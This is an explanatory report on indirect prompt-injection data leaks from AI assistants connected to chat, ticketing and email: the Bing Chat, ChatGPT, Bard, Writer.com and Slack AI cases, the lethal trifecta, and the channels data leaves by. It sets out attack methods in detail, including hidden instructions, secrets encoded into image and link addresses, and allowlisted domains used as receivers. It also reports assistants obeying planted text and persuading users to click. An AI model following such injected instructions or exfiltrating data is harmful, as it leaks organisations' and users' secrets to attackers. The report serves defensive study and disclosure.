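# Prompt-injection data leaks through the chat, ticketing and email integrations of AI assistants

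## How a connected assistant can be made to leak data

In a prompt-injection data leak, an AI assistant passes an organisation's private information to an outsider because it has followed instructions that the outsider wrote. This can happen with assistants that companies connect to their chat, ticketing and email systems, such as the one built into the chat program Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot, or a general chatbot connected to the ticketing system Jira. Some of the text these assistants read comes from outside the company, such as a customer's ticket, a supplier's message in a shared channel or a stranger's email. An outsider can therefore give the assistant instructions without a password, by including them in a message it will read.

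In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. In the direct kind, the attacker is the person typing to the assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text for a search to turn up, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text, for instance to someone whose email program includes a language model. It also described a possible future attack on personal assistants that read emails, look up personal data and send emails accordingly. By July 2025, indirect prompt injection was among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft (2025). Microsoft noted that the attack needs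 no special file format and can be carried out with a plain text file.

### Retrieval, and why the model cannot tell whose text it reads

These assistants run on large language models, programs that take in text and predict how it continues. A general model does not contain a particular company's messages, so the product has to supply them through retrieval. When an employee asks a question, the software searches messages, mail or files, selects the passages that look most relevant, and copies them into the model's input with the question. Slack says that in its version, ranking models find and sort the material, the language model receives only what the task needs, and the input contains nothing the person asking could not already open.

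That last rule offers real protection, but it limits which messages can be read without regard to who wrote them. An employee may legitimately see a message from someone who should have no say in what the assistant does. *Data exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in 2024, showed that a message in a public channel could affect the answer given to an employee who had never joined that channel.

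After retrieval, the user's question and the retrieved passages reach the model as one continuous text. Vendors train these models to follow instructions in text, and a sentence in a retrieved email can look just like a request from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that the comparison most security engineers first make, to SQL injection, is misleading. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written site runs them. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argued that a language model has no such separation to enforce because it only predicts the next token. He concluded that developers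 may never be able to fix prompt injection as fully as they fixed SQL injection.

Current models receive their input in labelled blocks, called roles, which separate the vendor's or developer's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools. Models are trained to give some roles priority over others, but they can still mistake one role for another. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in each label in turn and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that a label leaves. They then applied it to text whose style and label disagreed, and found that text written like a user's request registered inside the model as a user's request, even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data,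 the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

This is stronger evidence than a list of successful attacks because it locates the problem in the model, not in one vendor's poorly built product. The problem may not be permanent, however. *ASIDE* (2025) notes that an ordinary model encodes a word the same way whether it belongs to an instruction or to data, and proposes an architecture that rotates the numerical representation of data so that the two differ from the start. Models built this way separated instructions from data better, even without safety training. Better separation makes a leak less likely but does not rule it out, and defenders whose inboxes accept mail from anyone still have to plan for an attack that succeeds.

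### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", decades before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into software a machine can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

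Nothing in the story malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the request of whoever ran it, and no way to indicate which one a given action relied on. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that acts for someone who lacks that access. A connected assistant closely fits this description because its access comes from the employee who asks a question, while some of its instructions may come from whoever wrote the email it has just retrieved.

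The parallel fails at the remedy. Hardy proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it, so that a user could never point the compiler at a file the user had no right to touch. That works if the program can keep apart the requests of the two parties it serves. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot, and recommends designing around this. One rule, which David C takes from an exchange between two programmers on the social network X, is that while a model handles text from some party, it should hold only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. The rule is attractive, but an assistant following it could not search the company's files while drafting an answer to that email, and many companies connect an assistant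 to do exactly that.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate outside the organisation. The third is an outbound channel, which is any route by which an assistant's output, or a request it causes, reaches a person or server outside the organisation. Moving private data along such a route to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration.

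An assistant can leak data only if it has access to secrets, reads text from outsiders and can send data out, so removing any one of these prevents a leak. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and can send replies, but has no access to internal files, may send a foolish reply, but it will contain no secrets. If the assistant reads only what trusted staff have written, an outsider has no way to instruct it. If it reads both secrets and strangers' text but has no outbound channel, it may follow an injected instruction without leaking any data, though the employee might still get a false or useless summary.

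The argument is practical because removing a capability works however an attack is worded, so the defence does not depend on recognising the attack. Willison is scornful of products that promise to catch 95% of injections, because an attacker can keep rewording until one gets through. In his running notes on disclosed cases, he judges the outbound channel to be generally the easiest of the three capabilities to remove, and he observes that vendors have usually made their fixes there.

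But the capability has to be removed completely. Microsoft points out that any effect of a tool that an outsider can observe may serve as a covert channel, perhaps carrying only a single bit each time. The three capabilities also tend to be added separately and combined by accident. Many connections are now made through MCP servers, which follow a common standard called the Model Context Protocol and let an assistant read and act in another product. An administrator might approve a connector to the document store on Monday and one to the support inbox on Thursday. Each is harmless by itself, but together they give the assistant all three capabilities. An ordinary mailbox provides all three by itself, because it holds private correspondence, accepts text from anyone, and can send messages.

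### How a web address carries data to a server

Data can leave in an email or, less obviously, in a web address. Many of the disclosed leaks involve web addresses. Requesting an address delivers its text to whoever runs the server named in it. For example, when someone looks up Leeds on a weather site, the browser requests an address ending in "city=Leeds". The server uses that ending to choose a forecast, and it commonly logs the whole address too. The site's owner then has a record that someone asked about Leeds, even if the forecast never appeared on the screen.

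OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an injected instruction may induce a model to write a web address that names the attacker's server and contains private information from the conversation. No data leaks until a program requests that address, which can happen in four ways.

The assistant may show a link that sends the data out when the employee clicks it and the browser makes the request. This is called a one-click leak. If the assistant's answer contains the address of an image, the program displaying the answer may load the image automatically, contacting the server named in the address. Chatbots leaked data this way in the first cases of 2023. An image loaded like this is called a rendered image, and a leak through it is zero-click because the victim need do nothing beyond ordinary use.

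Chat programs often show a posted link's title and picture, a preview they create by automatically fetching the link, which is called unfurling. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, Slack's servers fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to, and by default they do this for messages from both apps and people. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a 2024 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains that when an assistant posts a link in chat, this fetch alone sends any data in the address to the server that receives the request. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* (February 2026) likewise notes that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click, without anyone clicking. Slack now advises developers to consider turning off previews for messages written by a language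 model.

In the remaining case, the assistant requests the address itself, using a tool for opening web pages. To guard against leaks, OpenAI lets its agents automatically load only addresses that an independent crawler has already found on the public web, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. For any other address, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI chose this over a plain list of trusted sites partly because many respectable sites redirect visitors, so a request to a trusted site can end up at an untrusted one.

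Which defence works depends on which machine sends the request. A content security policy, which the browser enforces, lists the servers from which a page may load images and other material. It can stop the browser from requesting an image from an unlisted server, but it has no effect on a preview, which Slack's own servers fetch, or on a page that the assistant's tool opens from the vendor's data centre. A company that has closed one of these routes therefore still knows little about whether the others are open.

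### Where outsiders can write and where they can read

Some leaks need no web address, because the outsider can read the place where the assistant writes. The clearest example is a shared channel, a chat channel whose members belong to more than one organisation. Slack's version, Slack Connect, allows up to 250 organisations in a channel, and all of them can post, share files and read the channel's history. People from outside can access only the channels they have accepted an invitation to.

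 Slack also tells the makers of apps that handle sensitive internal data to ask for confirmation before sharing it with an external partner.

Ticketing systems keep public and internal comments in the same ticket. Atlassian's *Communicate with customers and team members from the work item view* describes how support staff in Jira Service Management can add either a public reply, which typically reaches the customer by email and also appears in the customer portal, or an internal note, which the customer cannot see. An assistant with permission to write both can disclose data by posting a public reply when it should have written an internal note.

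| Channel | Who outside can write into it | Who outside can receive from it | Must a person act for data to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace channel | Nobody directly, though members may paste or upload outsiders' text | Nobody directly; data leaves through a link or image in the assistant's answer | For a plain link, yes: a click. For an image or preview, no |
| Shared channel | Members from every connected organisation | The same members | No, if the assistant may post there unasked |
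| Link preview | Nobody; it only carries data out | Whoever runs the server named in the link | No |
| Rendered image | Nobody; it only carries data out | Whoever runs the server named in the image address | No |
| Ticket comment | The customer who raised the ticket | That customer, from a public reply; nobody outside, from an internal note | Only if staff must approve public replies |
| Email reply | Anyone who knows the address | The recipients of the reply | Only if a person must press send |

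Outsiders can both write and read messages in shared channels, tickets and email, so an attacker can inject instructions and receive private data in the same conversation. Filters on links and images do not help there, because the data leaves as ordinary text in a reply. Having a person read the reply before it is sent does help. Microsoft gives the example of Copilot in Outlook, which drafts a message but leaves the user to approve and send it. This protection works only if the user actually reads the drafts, and agents that answer email automatically do not have it.

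### Why security agents are a hard case

A security agent is an AI assistant that investigates alerts, reported emails or incidents for a security team, and the usual advice fits it badly. It reads what attackers write: phishing emails, tickets from worried staff with the suspicious message attached, and logs containing text supplied by visitors to a system. An attack on an ordinary assistant depends on retrieval picking up the planted text, whereas a security team sends suspicious material to its agent on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD)'s *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies, illustrates the risk with malicious prompts in phishing emails, aimed at agents that monitor email. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* reports that the guidance also lists confused-deputy scenarios among the dangers of giving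 agents over-broad access. Yet an investigation needs broad access. The agent may see passwords and keys that turn up in logs, the names of compromised accounts, and how much the defenders have worked out so far, which would be very useful to the intruder under investigation. ASD (2026) warned in July that autonomy, tool access and operational privileges together make prompt injection and data compromise possible. Of Willison's three capabilities, a security team can hardly avoid exposure to untrusted content and can only reduce access to private data, so most of the protection has to come from controlling what the agent can send and which addresses its output can cause other programs to fetch.

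## 2023: chatbots leak data through images they display

When Greshake and colleagues began their experiments, there were almost no connected assistants to attack, so they built one. It was a chat program that ran on an OpenAI model and had tools to search the web, read the page on the user's screen, fetch a web address, look up contacts and send email. Everything around the model was simulated, so searches returned prepared text and no request reached a real server. The first version of their paper, titled *More than you've asked for* and released in February 2023, covered only this mock-up. A revision in May added tests on two real products, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

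The email test most resembled the assistants that companies now connect to their mailboxes. The mock assistant followed instructions in an incoming message to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, where other assistants could do the same. Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to target personal assistants of this kind, as well as automated defences such as spam detection, which have to read whatever a stranger sends. They mentioned Microsoft 365 Copilot as a product that was beginning to process messages automatically, but could not test it because they had no access.

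The researchers tested Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the page on screen with the user's permission. They placed instructions in a part of a page's code that browsers do not display. In one session, a researcher playing a journalist asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, began asking personal questions and, once it had the journalist's name, offered a link with a code supposedly made from that name and urged the journalist to follow it. The instructions had set the goal, but the model worked out how to persuade the journalist. Bing Chat normally ended a conversation when a user typed a forbidden prompt, but its filter did not cover the web pages it read, so the same kind of text got through there. Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (2023), posted on 1 March, called letting chatbots consume arbitrary text from untrusted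 sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

These tests showed that text on a page could steer a real product, but they did not measure how often it would. Greshake and colleagues left success rates to later work, noting only that their instructions often worked on the first try. In the Copilot test, which concerned code suggestions rather than leaks, the manipulation had much less effect inside larger programs. The Bing Chat leak required the victim to reveal something in conversation and then click a link. Within weeks, other researchers had found a method that required neither step.

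### Why a displayed image needs no click

Chatbots write their answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation to mark formatting. For example, asterisks around a word make it bold or italic, and a slightly longer pattern containing a caption and a web address stands for an image. The model only produces these characters and makes no network requests. The program that displays the answer converts them into HTML, the language of web pages, and turns the image pattern into an image element with that address as its source. The browser immediately requests the address because it needs the image to finish drawing the page. As with the weather site, the server receives everything in the address.

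The leak requires no click because browsers load images without asking. Newsletter senders have long used this behaviour to find out who opened an email. The victim may not notice the image. Roman Samoilenko, who found the leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, used one that was a single pixel in size.

In Samoilenko's version, a malicious website added instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, and the visitor then had to paste that text into ChatGPT (Willison, 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*). Pasting became unnecessary once chatbots could read web pages themselves.

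### Two reports, a day apart

In early April 2023, Johann Rehberger independently found the same flaw in Microsoft and OpenAI products. He reported it to Microsoft on 8 April and to OpenAI the next day, and the two companies gave opposite responses.

Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes the Microsoft case. An attacker could plant instructions on a page that the user had open while talking to Bing Chat, using a reader's comment or an advertisement, without the site owner's involvement. The instructions could expose the rest of the page and the conversation. In the demonstration, Bing Chat put a secret from further down the page into an image address, and loading the image sent the secret to Rehberger's server. The image appeared only after a couple more exchanges, when a victim would have had little reason to connect it with the comment. Any page that showed private material alongside strangers'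 text could have been a target.

Microsoft acknowledged the problem and told Rehberger on 15 June, about ten weeks after the report, that it had issued a fix. Rehberger's earlier tests no longer worked. At least part of the fix was a content security policy, which a website sends to the browser along with the page. Bing's policy allowed images from only a few of its own servers. The model may still have followed the injected instructions and written the image address, but the browser would not request an address on any other server, so the data stayed on the user's machine. This protection depends on which servers the policy allows.

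In ChatGPT, the untrusted content came through plugins, add-ons that let it read web pages and video transcripts or use services such as the travel site Expedia. The data at risk was the conversation history. In Rehberger's demonstration in *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), injected text on a web page took control of the chat and sent a secret phrase from earlier in the conversation to an outside server. Rehberger also showed that injected text could make ChatGPT call a second plugin, in this case to run a flight search the user had not requested. After some correspondence, OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* gives the formal decision as "won't fix" and thanks Microsoft, Anthropic and the automation company Zapier for dealing with the reports they received.

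OpenAI's answer had some merit, since its chatbot was meant to display images. But Microsoft kept the same feature and limited it to servers that Microsoft ran. Rehberger also suggested fixes unrelated to image display, such as no longer giving plugins access to the entire conversation, so that less data could be stolen through a hostile page.

### Google Bard had a policy already

In September 2023 Google gave its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, access to users' Gmail, documents and stored files. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger, working with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, exploited this access by putting instructions in an untrusted Google document. An attacker could share such a document with a victim who had not asked for it, and the instructions would take effect when the victim used Bard to search or discuss it. Bard followed the instructions and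 wrote an image address containing part of the conversation.

The browser at first refused to load the image because Bard had a content security policy, which lists the servers that images may be loaded from. However, the list covered every server under google.com and googleusercontent.com, and Google lets users run their own small programs on those domains through a service called Apps Script. Rehberger set up a program there that recorded any data included in the address used to reach it. Because google.com was on the list, the browser sent the request, and the program saved the conversation in a document that Rehberger controlled. The case was alarming because Bard had access to mail and files, though the demonstration took only text from the chat.

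Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September, and Google confirmed on 19 October that it had fixed it, without saying how. The policy had not changed and images still appeared, so Rehberger concluded that Google had probably started filtering the answers to keep private data out of image addresses. Google had treated the report as a vulnerability from the start and needed only a month, less than half the time Microsoft had taken. But the repair was harder to assess than a policy, which anyone can read in the browser. Reading the policies had allowed Rehberger to confirm Microsoft's repair and to notice how broad Google's list was.

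### Writer.com and the shared server

Writer.com generates text for businesses from their own files and from web pages that the user adds as sources. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) describes an attack on a user who uploads a file of client data and asks for a report based partly on a web article. The article contains instructions in white text on a white background. Writer.com's model follows them and adds an unrequested image to its answer, with the contents of the file in the image's address. PromptArmor's test file held invented social security numbers, revenue figures and salaries, all of which reached PromptArmor's server. The attack could also leak the chat history.

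Writer.com also had a content security policy, but it allowed images from any address under cloudfront.net, a domain used by Amazon's content delivery service. Amazon rents that service to other companies. If a website allows the whole domain because it needs a few files from it, it also allows files from every other customer.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Writer.com's chief technology officer and security team on 29 November 2023. Writer.com asked for more detail, and on 5 December answered that it did not consider this a security issue, because "real customer accounts do not have access to any website". PromptArmor replied that paid accounts had the same flaw and that it was going to publish. It heard nothing further and published on 15 December. By 19 December Writer.com had stopped displaying Markdown images and clickable links.

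This repair removed both images and links, so it went further than the ones at Microsoft and Google. PromptArmor had also demonstrated one-click leaks through a "learn more" link, which a policy on images alone would not have stopped. Removing both also meant there was no list of allowed servers to get wrong, but customers could no longer click through to a source.

### What a list of servers cannot check

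Bard and Writer.com both leaked data because a content security policy controls where a browser sends requests but not what data they contain. Under W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, an entry in the policy's list can name a server and, optionally, a path on it. An asterisk before the name allows every subdomain. No part of the entry limits the data in the rest of the address, so the policy prevents leaks only if no outsider can read what arrives at any of the listed servers.

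Allowing images from a domain can be unsafe even if a reputable company owns it. Large providers run services on their main domains that accept data from anyone and store it for whoever set them up. The email program Superhuman had this problem more than two years after Bard. Willison (2026) explained that its policy allowed images from docs.google.com, where Google also hosts online forms that can save answers sent in a web address. An injected email could therefore send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

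Redirects made OpenAI wary of a plain list of trusted sites, and they also weaken content security policies. One address that Microsoft allowed for Microsoft 365 Copilot forwarded requests to other servers and was part of a leak that became public in 2025. Lists of allowed sites can also go out of date. According to Willison's running notes, Salesforce's policy for its Agentforce assistant included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain in 2025 and, because the policy still allowed it, began receiving sales prospects' data there. Salesforce then corrected the list and added a separate control on the addresses its agent may write.

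The policy is still useful because it blocks every server that is not on the list, so an attacker has to find an exception. W3C describes it as defence in depth and warns that it "is not intended as a first line of defense" against injected content. That guidance is about attacks on ordinary web pages, where developers can also clean the input before displaying it. For a chatbot, the first line of defence would be a model that reliably ignores instructions in what it reads. No vendor had one in 2023, so they relied on the policy more than its designers intended. A defender reviewing an assistant can usefully check, for each server on the list, who can put a program, a form or a forwarding address there.

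### OpenAI checks addresses before displaying them

ChatGPT was still loading images from any server in November 2023, when OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could customise and share. Rehberger built one that offered to play tic-tac-toe, asked the player for personal details first and sent them to an outside server through a hidden image. OpenAI's publication check stopped an early version but let a later one through. The harmful instructions came from the GPT's maker rather than from something it read, so this was not strictly indirect prompt injection, but it showed that more than one kind of attacker could use image loading to steal data. Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* records that Rehberger reported the issue on 13 November and that OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable".

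OpenAI started to restrict images in ChatGPT just before Christmas. Rehberger noticed the restriction the morning after a live demonstration in which ChatGPT leaked a volunteer's conversation. Willison (2023) was discussing the change in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* by 21 December, more than eight months after the first report. OpenAI checked each image's address instead of using a fixed list. When an answer contained an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the address to OpenAI, and the browser requested the image only if OpenAI replied that the address was safe.

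Unlike a content security policy, such a check can in principle judge the whole address, including any data in it. It also gives the vendor a record of suspicious attempts. But its quality depends entirely on the rules for calling an address safe, which OpenAI did not publish. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger guessed that OpenAI might be checking whether the image was already in a search index. That would resemble the rule OpenAI described in 2026 for the pages its agents open. Rehberger called the change a step in the right direction, but found that small amounts of data could still leak.

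The other gap was in the phone apps. The protection worked only in programs that checked each image with OpenAI. The web page did this, but the iPhone app did not, and Rehberger thought the same was probably true on Android. Rehberger suggested moving the check to OpenAI's servers, where it would cover every app. Other vendors had the same problem. Anthropic fixed the image leak in Claude during 2023, but Rehberger later found one in Claude's iPhone app, which Anthropic had fixed by December 2024. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that ChatGPT was again automatically loading images from web pages it had summarised.

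### A display bug

The repairs made by the end of 2023 showed that most of the people involved treated these leaks as a fault in how chatbots display their answers, which each vendor could fix in its own product. Microsoft had restricted images in Bing Chat and, as Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes, fixed a variant in its developer tools. Google, Anthropic and Writer.com had closed the leaks that researchers had shown them, and OpenAI had finally begun to. As far as outsiders could tell, the repairs limited which addresses were displayed or what they contained, but the model was just as likely as before to follow instructions in a web page.

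This was a sensible way to stop these leaks, since the chatbots of 2023 had few other ways to send data out. But Greshake and colleagues had written that it was hard to imagine a foolproof solution to the underlying weakness, and had compared vendors' repairs to "Whack-A-Mole". In December 2023, two months after Google had repaired Bard, Rehberger told Google that its research assistant NotebookLM had the same image leak. Google fixed it on 18 April 2024.

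## August 2024: Slack AI, and who can read and write in a company's chat

Most of the chatbots of 2023 leaked data after a user opened a web page or chose a source for the chatbot to read. Slack AI, which answers employees' questions from their company's Slack messages, found its own sources, so an employee could bring an attacker's text into the conversation by asking a question. In August 2024 PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use this to steal secrets from private channels they could not open.

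### From a one-member channel to a private key

Every member of a Slack workspace, the area that holds a company's channels, can read its public channels without joining them. Slack AI searched all of these channels, as well as the private channels and direct messages of the person asking. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a developer had saved an API key, a kind of password that programs use to identify themselves, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel and posted a message there. Nobody else joined the channel, and colleagues would see it only if they searched for it.

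The developer then asked Slack AI for the key. Slack AI found both the developer's note and the attacker's post and copied them into the model's input. The post contained instructions for answering anyone who asked about that key. Slack AI followed them and, instead of the key, displayed a false error message with a link for logging in again. The model had added the key to the link's address, which pointed to a server the attacker controlled, so the key went to that server when the developer clicked.

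The attacker never typed anything to Slack AI and did not know the key when writing the post. Slack AI could read both messages because the developer could, so it was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler.

Willison pointed out that the API key was only an example and that the same method could put other private details into a link. PromptArmor argued that an attacker doesn't need to know which secrets a company keeps in Slack. The attacker does need some luck or insight, because the search has to return the planted message when the victim asks a question. In the demonstration, the message named the same service as the developer's key. The search also returned other messages about API keys, which PromptArmor took as a sign that a less specific message might work too. That seems plausible, but the demonstration didn't establish it.

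### A citation that left out the attacker

Slack AI's answers include citations, which are numbered links to the messages behind them. Here the only citation linked to the developer's private channel. PromptArmor considered that a fault in itself, since Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer. The attacker's post was also missing from the first page of ordinary search results. A developer who checked the citation would have found their own note, and a security team investigating the stolen key would have had little evidence pointing to the attacker's channel.

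PromptArmor's second demonstration used Slack AI for phishing. A user asked for a summary of the day's messages from a particular colleague, such as a manager. The attacker had again posted instructions in a one-member public channel, this time mentioning that colleague, and Slack AI answered with a link to the attacker's site. The address contained no private data, so the attacker would gain something only if the user entered a password on the site. This time the citation led to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that what Slack AI cited depended a good deal on chance. Citations could therefore help an investigator, but a message that Slack AI had not cited might still have influenced its answer.

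### "Intended behavior"

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor sent videos and screenshots and said it planned to publish. After another exchange on 16 August, Slack said on 19 August that it had reviewed the evidence and found it insufficient. It said the information in the first video came from a public channel, which any member can search without joining, and called this "intended behavior". PromptArmor published its report on 20 August. Slack deployed a patch the same day and issued an advisory on 21 August.

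Slack had described its search correctly, and the developer was entitled to read the attacker's message. PromptArmor's complaint was that Slack AI had obeyed that message while handling a private one, which caused the leak. Slack also seems to have relied on a citation in the video, since it wrote that the information was in a public channel "as shown in the reference". A citation can show where a passage came from, but not whether the model treated it as information or as a command.

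On the day of publication, Willison wrote that the reply showed Slack did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem. But PromptArmor credited Slack's security team with answering quickly and making a real effort to understand, and said the whole industry still misunderstood prompt injection. Writer.com had also dismissed a PromptArmor report, then fixed its product within days of publication.

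Slack (2024) said in its advisory that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an existing account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data. Slack had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain the patch, so customers could not tell whether it had changed the search, the model's instructions or the links allowed in answers. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, Slack did not directly confirm that it had patched the flaw PromptArmor described, although the advisory mentioned a researcher's blog post of the same date.

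### How limited the circumstances were

Slack was right that the attack depended on several conditions. The attacker needed an account, and the victim had to ask a question that brought up the planted message and then click a link. Someone with no connection to the company could not have carried out the attack as PromptArmor demonstrated it.

But any account that could post in a public channel would have been enough. PromptArmor noted that insiders were already a problem for companies using Slack, and cited past leaks at Disney, Uber, Electronic Arts and Twitter. Someone who takes over a junior employee's account can normally read the public channels and any private ones that employee belongs to. With Slack AI, the intruder could also try to obtain the private messages of anyone who asked it the right question. Getting that person to click a link was harder than getting an account, though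 the link appeared in an answer from the company's own assistant. In some products, link previews would later remove the need for a click.

PromptArmor also argued that an attacker might soon be able to do this without an account. On 14 August, the day of the report, Slack AI began using uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents in its answers. If an employee downloaded a PDF containing hidden instructions and uploaded it to Slack, Slack AI could retrieve text written by an outsider. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change and had not tried this attack, but thought it highly likely to work. It advised administrators to restrict Slack AI's access to files until Slack had dealt with the problem.

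Some evidence supported this view, because PromptArmor had made Writer.com follow hidden white text in a web article eight months earlier. But Writer.com was a different product, and nobody outside Slack knew whether the 20 August patch covered files. SC Media asked Salesforce, which owns Slack, but got no answer to that question. Slack still searches most types of uploaded files by default, though owners and administrators can restrict this.

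### Outsiders who belong in the chat

An "existing account" can belong to a contractor, intern or client as well as an employee, because Slack offers guest accounts for them. A single-channel guest can use one channel, and a multi-channel guest can use as many as the company chooses. Single-channel guests are free, and a company may have five for every paid active member, so a firm with 200 paid members could admit 1,000. Guests can read the message and file history of their channels and send direct messages to people in them.

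Guests cannot use AI apps or agents, according to Slack's current guide to them. A guest therefore cannot ask an assistant for internal information, but an assistant can still read what the guest writes. If an administrator adds a guest to a public channel, every member can search the guest's messages there. PromptArmor did not demonstrate an attack from a guest account, but these rules allow a contractor with guest access to post text that an employee's assistant may retrieve.

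Slack recommends a Slack Connect channel instead when the outside person's company also uses Slack. The inviting company can choose whether its partners may only post or may also invite others, such as their own colleagues. Slack tells developers that each company can also set the channel as public or private on its own side. If a company makes the channel public internally, its employees can search what a supplier writes there without ever having joined.

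Microsoft Teams admits outsiders in similar ways. Guests receive an account in the host company's directory and can do much of what ordinary team members do, while external participants in shared channels sign in with the identity they already have. A separate feature called external access lets people find, call and chat with users in other organisations. It is on by default, according to Licensing School, a guide to Microsoft's products, so a company that has never invited a guest may still have outsiders' messages in its employees' chats.

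### What an assistant may read, and who sees the answer

An outsider's message is harmless if the assistant never retrieves it, and a secret in an answer does no damage if only the person who asked can see it. Whether the assistant retrieves outsiders' messages and who can see its answers depend on the product and where someone uses it. The table below lists the rules Slack and Microsoft have set. The rows on apps cover Slack's Real-time Search API, which other companies' apps use to search Slack messages.

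| Assistant and place | What it may draw on | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slack's own AI search | All public channels, and the asker's private channels, direct messages and files | The asker, unless the asker shares it |
| App searching from a public Slack channel | Public channels | The channel's members, or only the asker if the reply is private |
| App searching from a private Slack channel | That channel and public channels | The same |
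| App searching from a Slack Connect channel | That channel only | Members from every connected company, or only the asker if the reply is private |
| Copilot added to a Teams group chat (preview) | Documents, chats and channels the asker can open, and the web if allowed | Everyone in the chat, once the asker has approved any answer based on sources that some members cannot open |
| Teams channel agent | The channel's conversations, plans and meetings | Every channel member, but it declines to answer if outsiders belong to the channel |

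The strictest rule applies to Teams channels. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) describes a test in a shared channel where the agent declined to answer because external people were present. It also declined in teams with guests. The reviewer called the restriction "just silly", since companies that pay for Copilot are often the ones that work with outsiders, and guessed that a permissions problem might be the cause. The rule prevents the agent from posting internal information where an outsider can read it, but it also makes the agent useless in channels that include a supplier or client.

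Slack's rule for Slack Connect channels is a better compromise. An app can still answer questions there, but according to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, it can search only that channel, whose history the outside members can already read. If an injected instruction tells the app to look for passwords in another channel, the search will not return them.

Microsoft took a different approach for Copilot in group chats, a feature still in preview. Copilot can draw on everything the asker can open, including material that others in the chat cannot. When an answer uses such material, the asker sees it first and can approve or reject it. If the asker rejects it, the others learn only that Copilot could not share a response. As with Copilot's email drafts, the check depends on careful reading, and the asker also has to notice anything the others should not see.

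Other assistants now work in channels too. Salesforce lets employees tag Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, into a channel, where it says Slackbot works for the whole team. In July 2026 Slack (2026) announced Claude Tag, which lets Anthropic's Claude read a channel's conversation and post its work there. Slack has retired a narrower assistant called Channel Expert, which used Slack data only from the channel it served. Companies have been unable to add it since 4 May 2026, and Slack directs them to Slackbot. An assistant with wider access can answer more questions, but who can read its answers matters more.

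### A post can be the leak

An assistant can leak data in a shared channel without a link. Suppose a retailer discovers an intruder in its network and opens a shared channel with its hosting company, which is helping to investigate. The retailer's incident bot reads the security team's private channel, the case file and the shared channel, and posts a progress summary in the shared channel every hour.

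The intruder has also taken over an account at the hosting company and uses it to post instructions for the bot in the channel. The bot follows them when it reads the channel to prepare its next summary. The summary lists the accounts that the retailer knows the intruder controls and when the retailer plans to block them. The intruder reads the summary in the channel.

The data leaked when the bot posted the summary, because Slack delivers an app's messages to everyone in a shared channel. Nobody clicked anything, and the summary contained no link or image. The same leak could happen without an attacker if an analyst asked the bot for the latest findings and forgot that the hosting company could read the answer.

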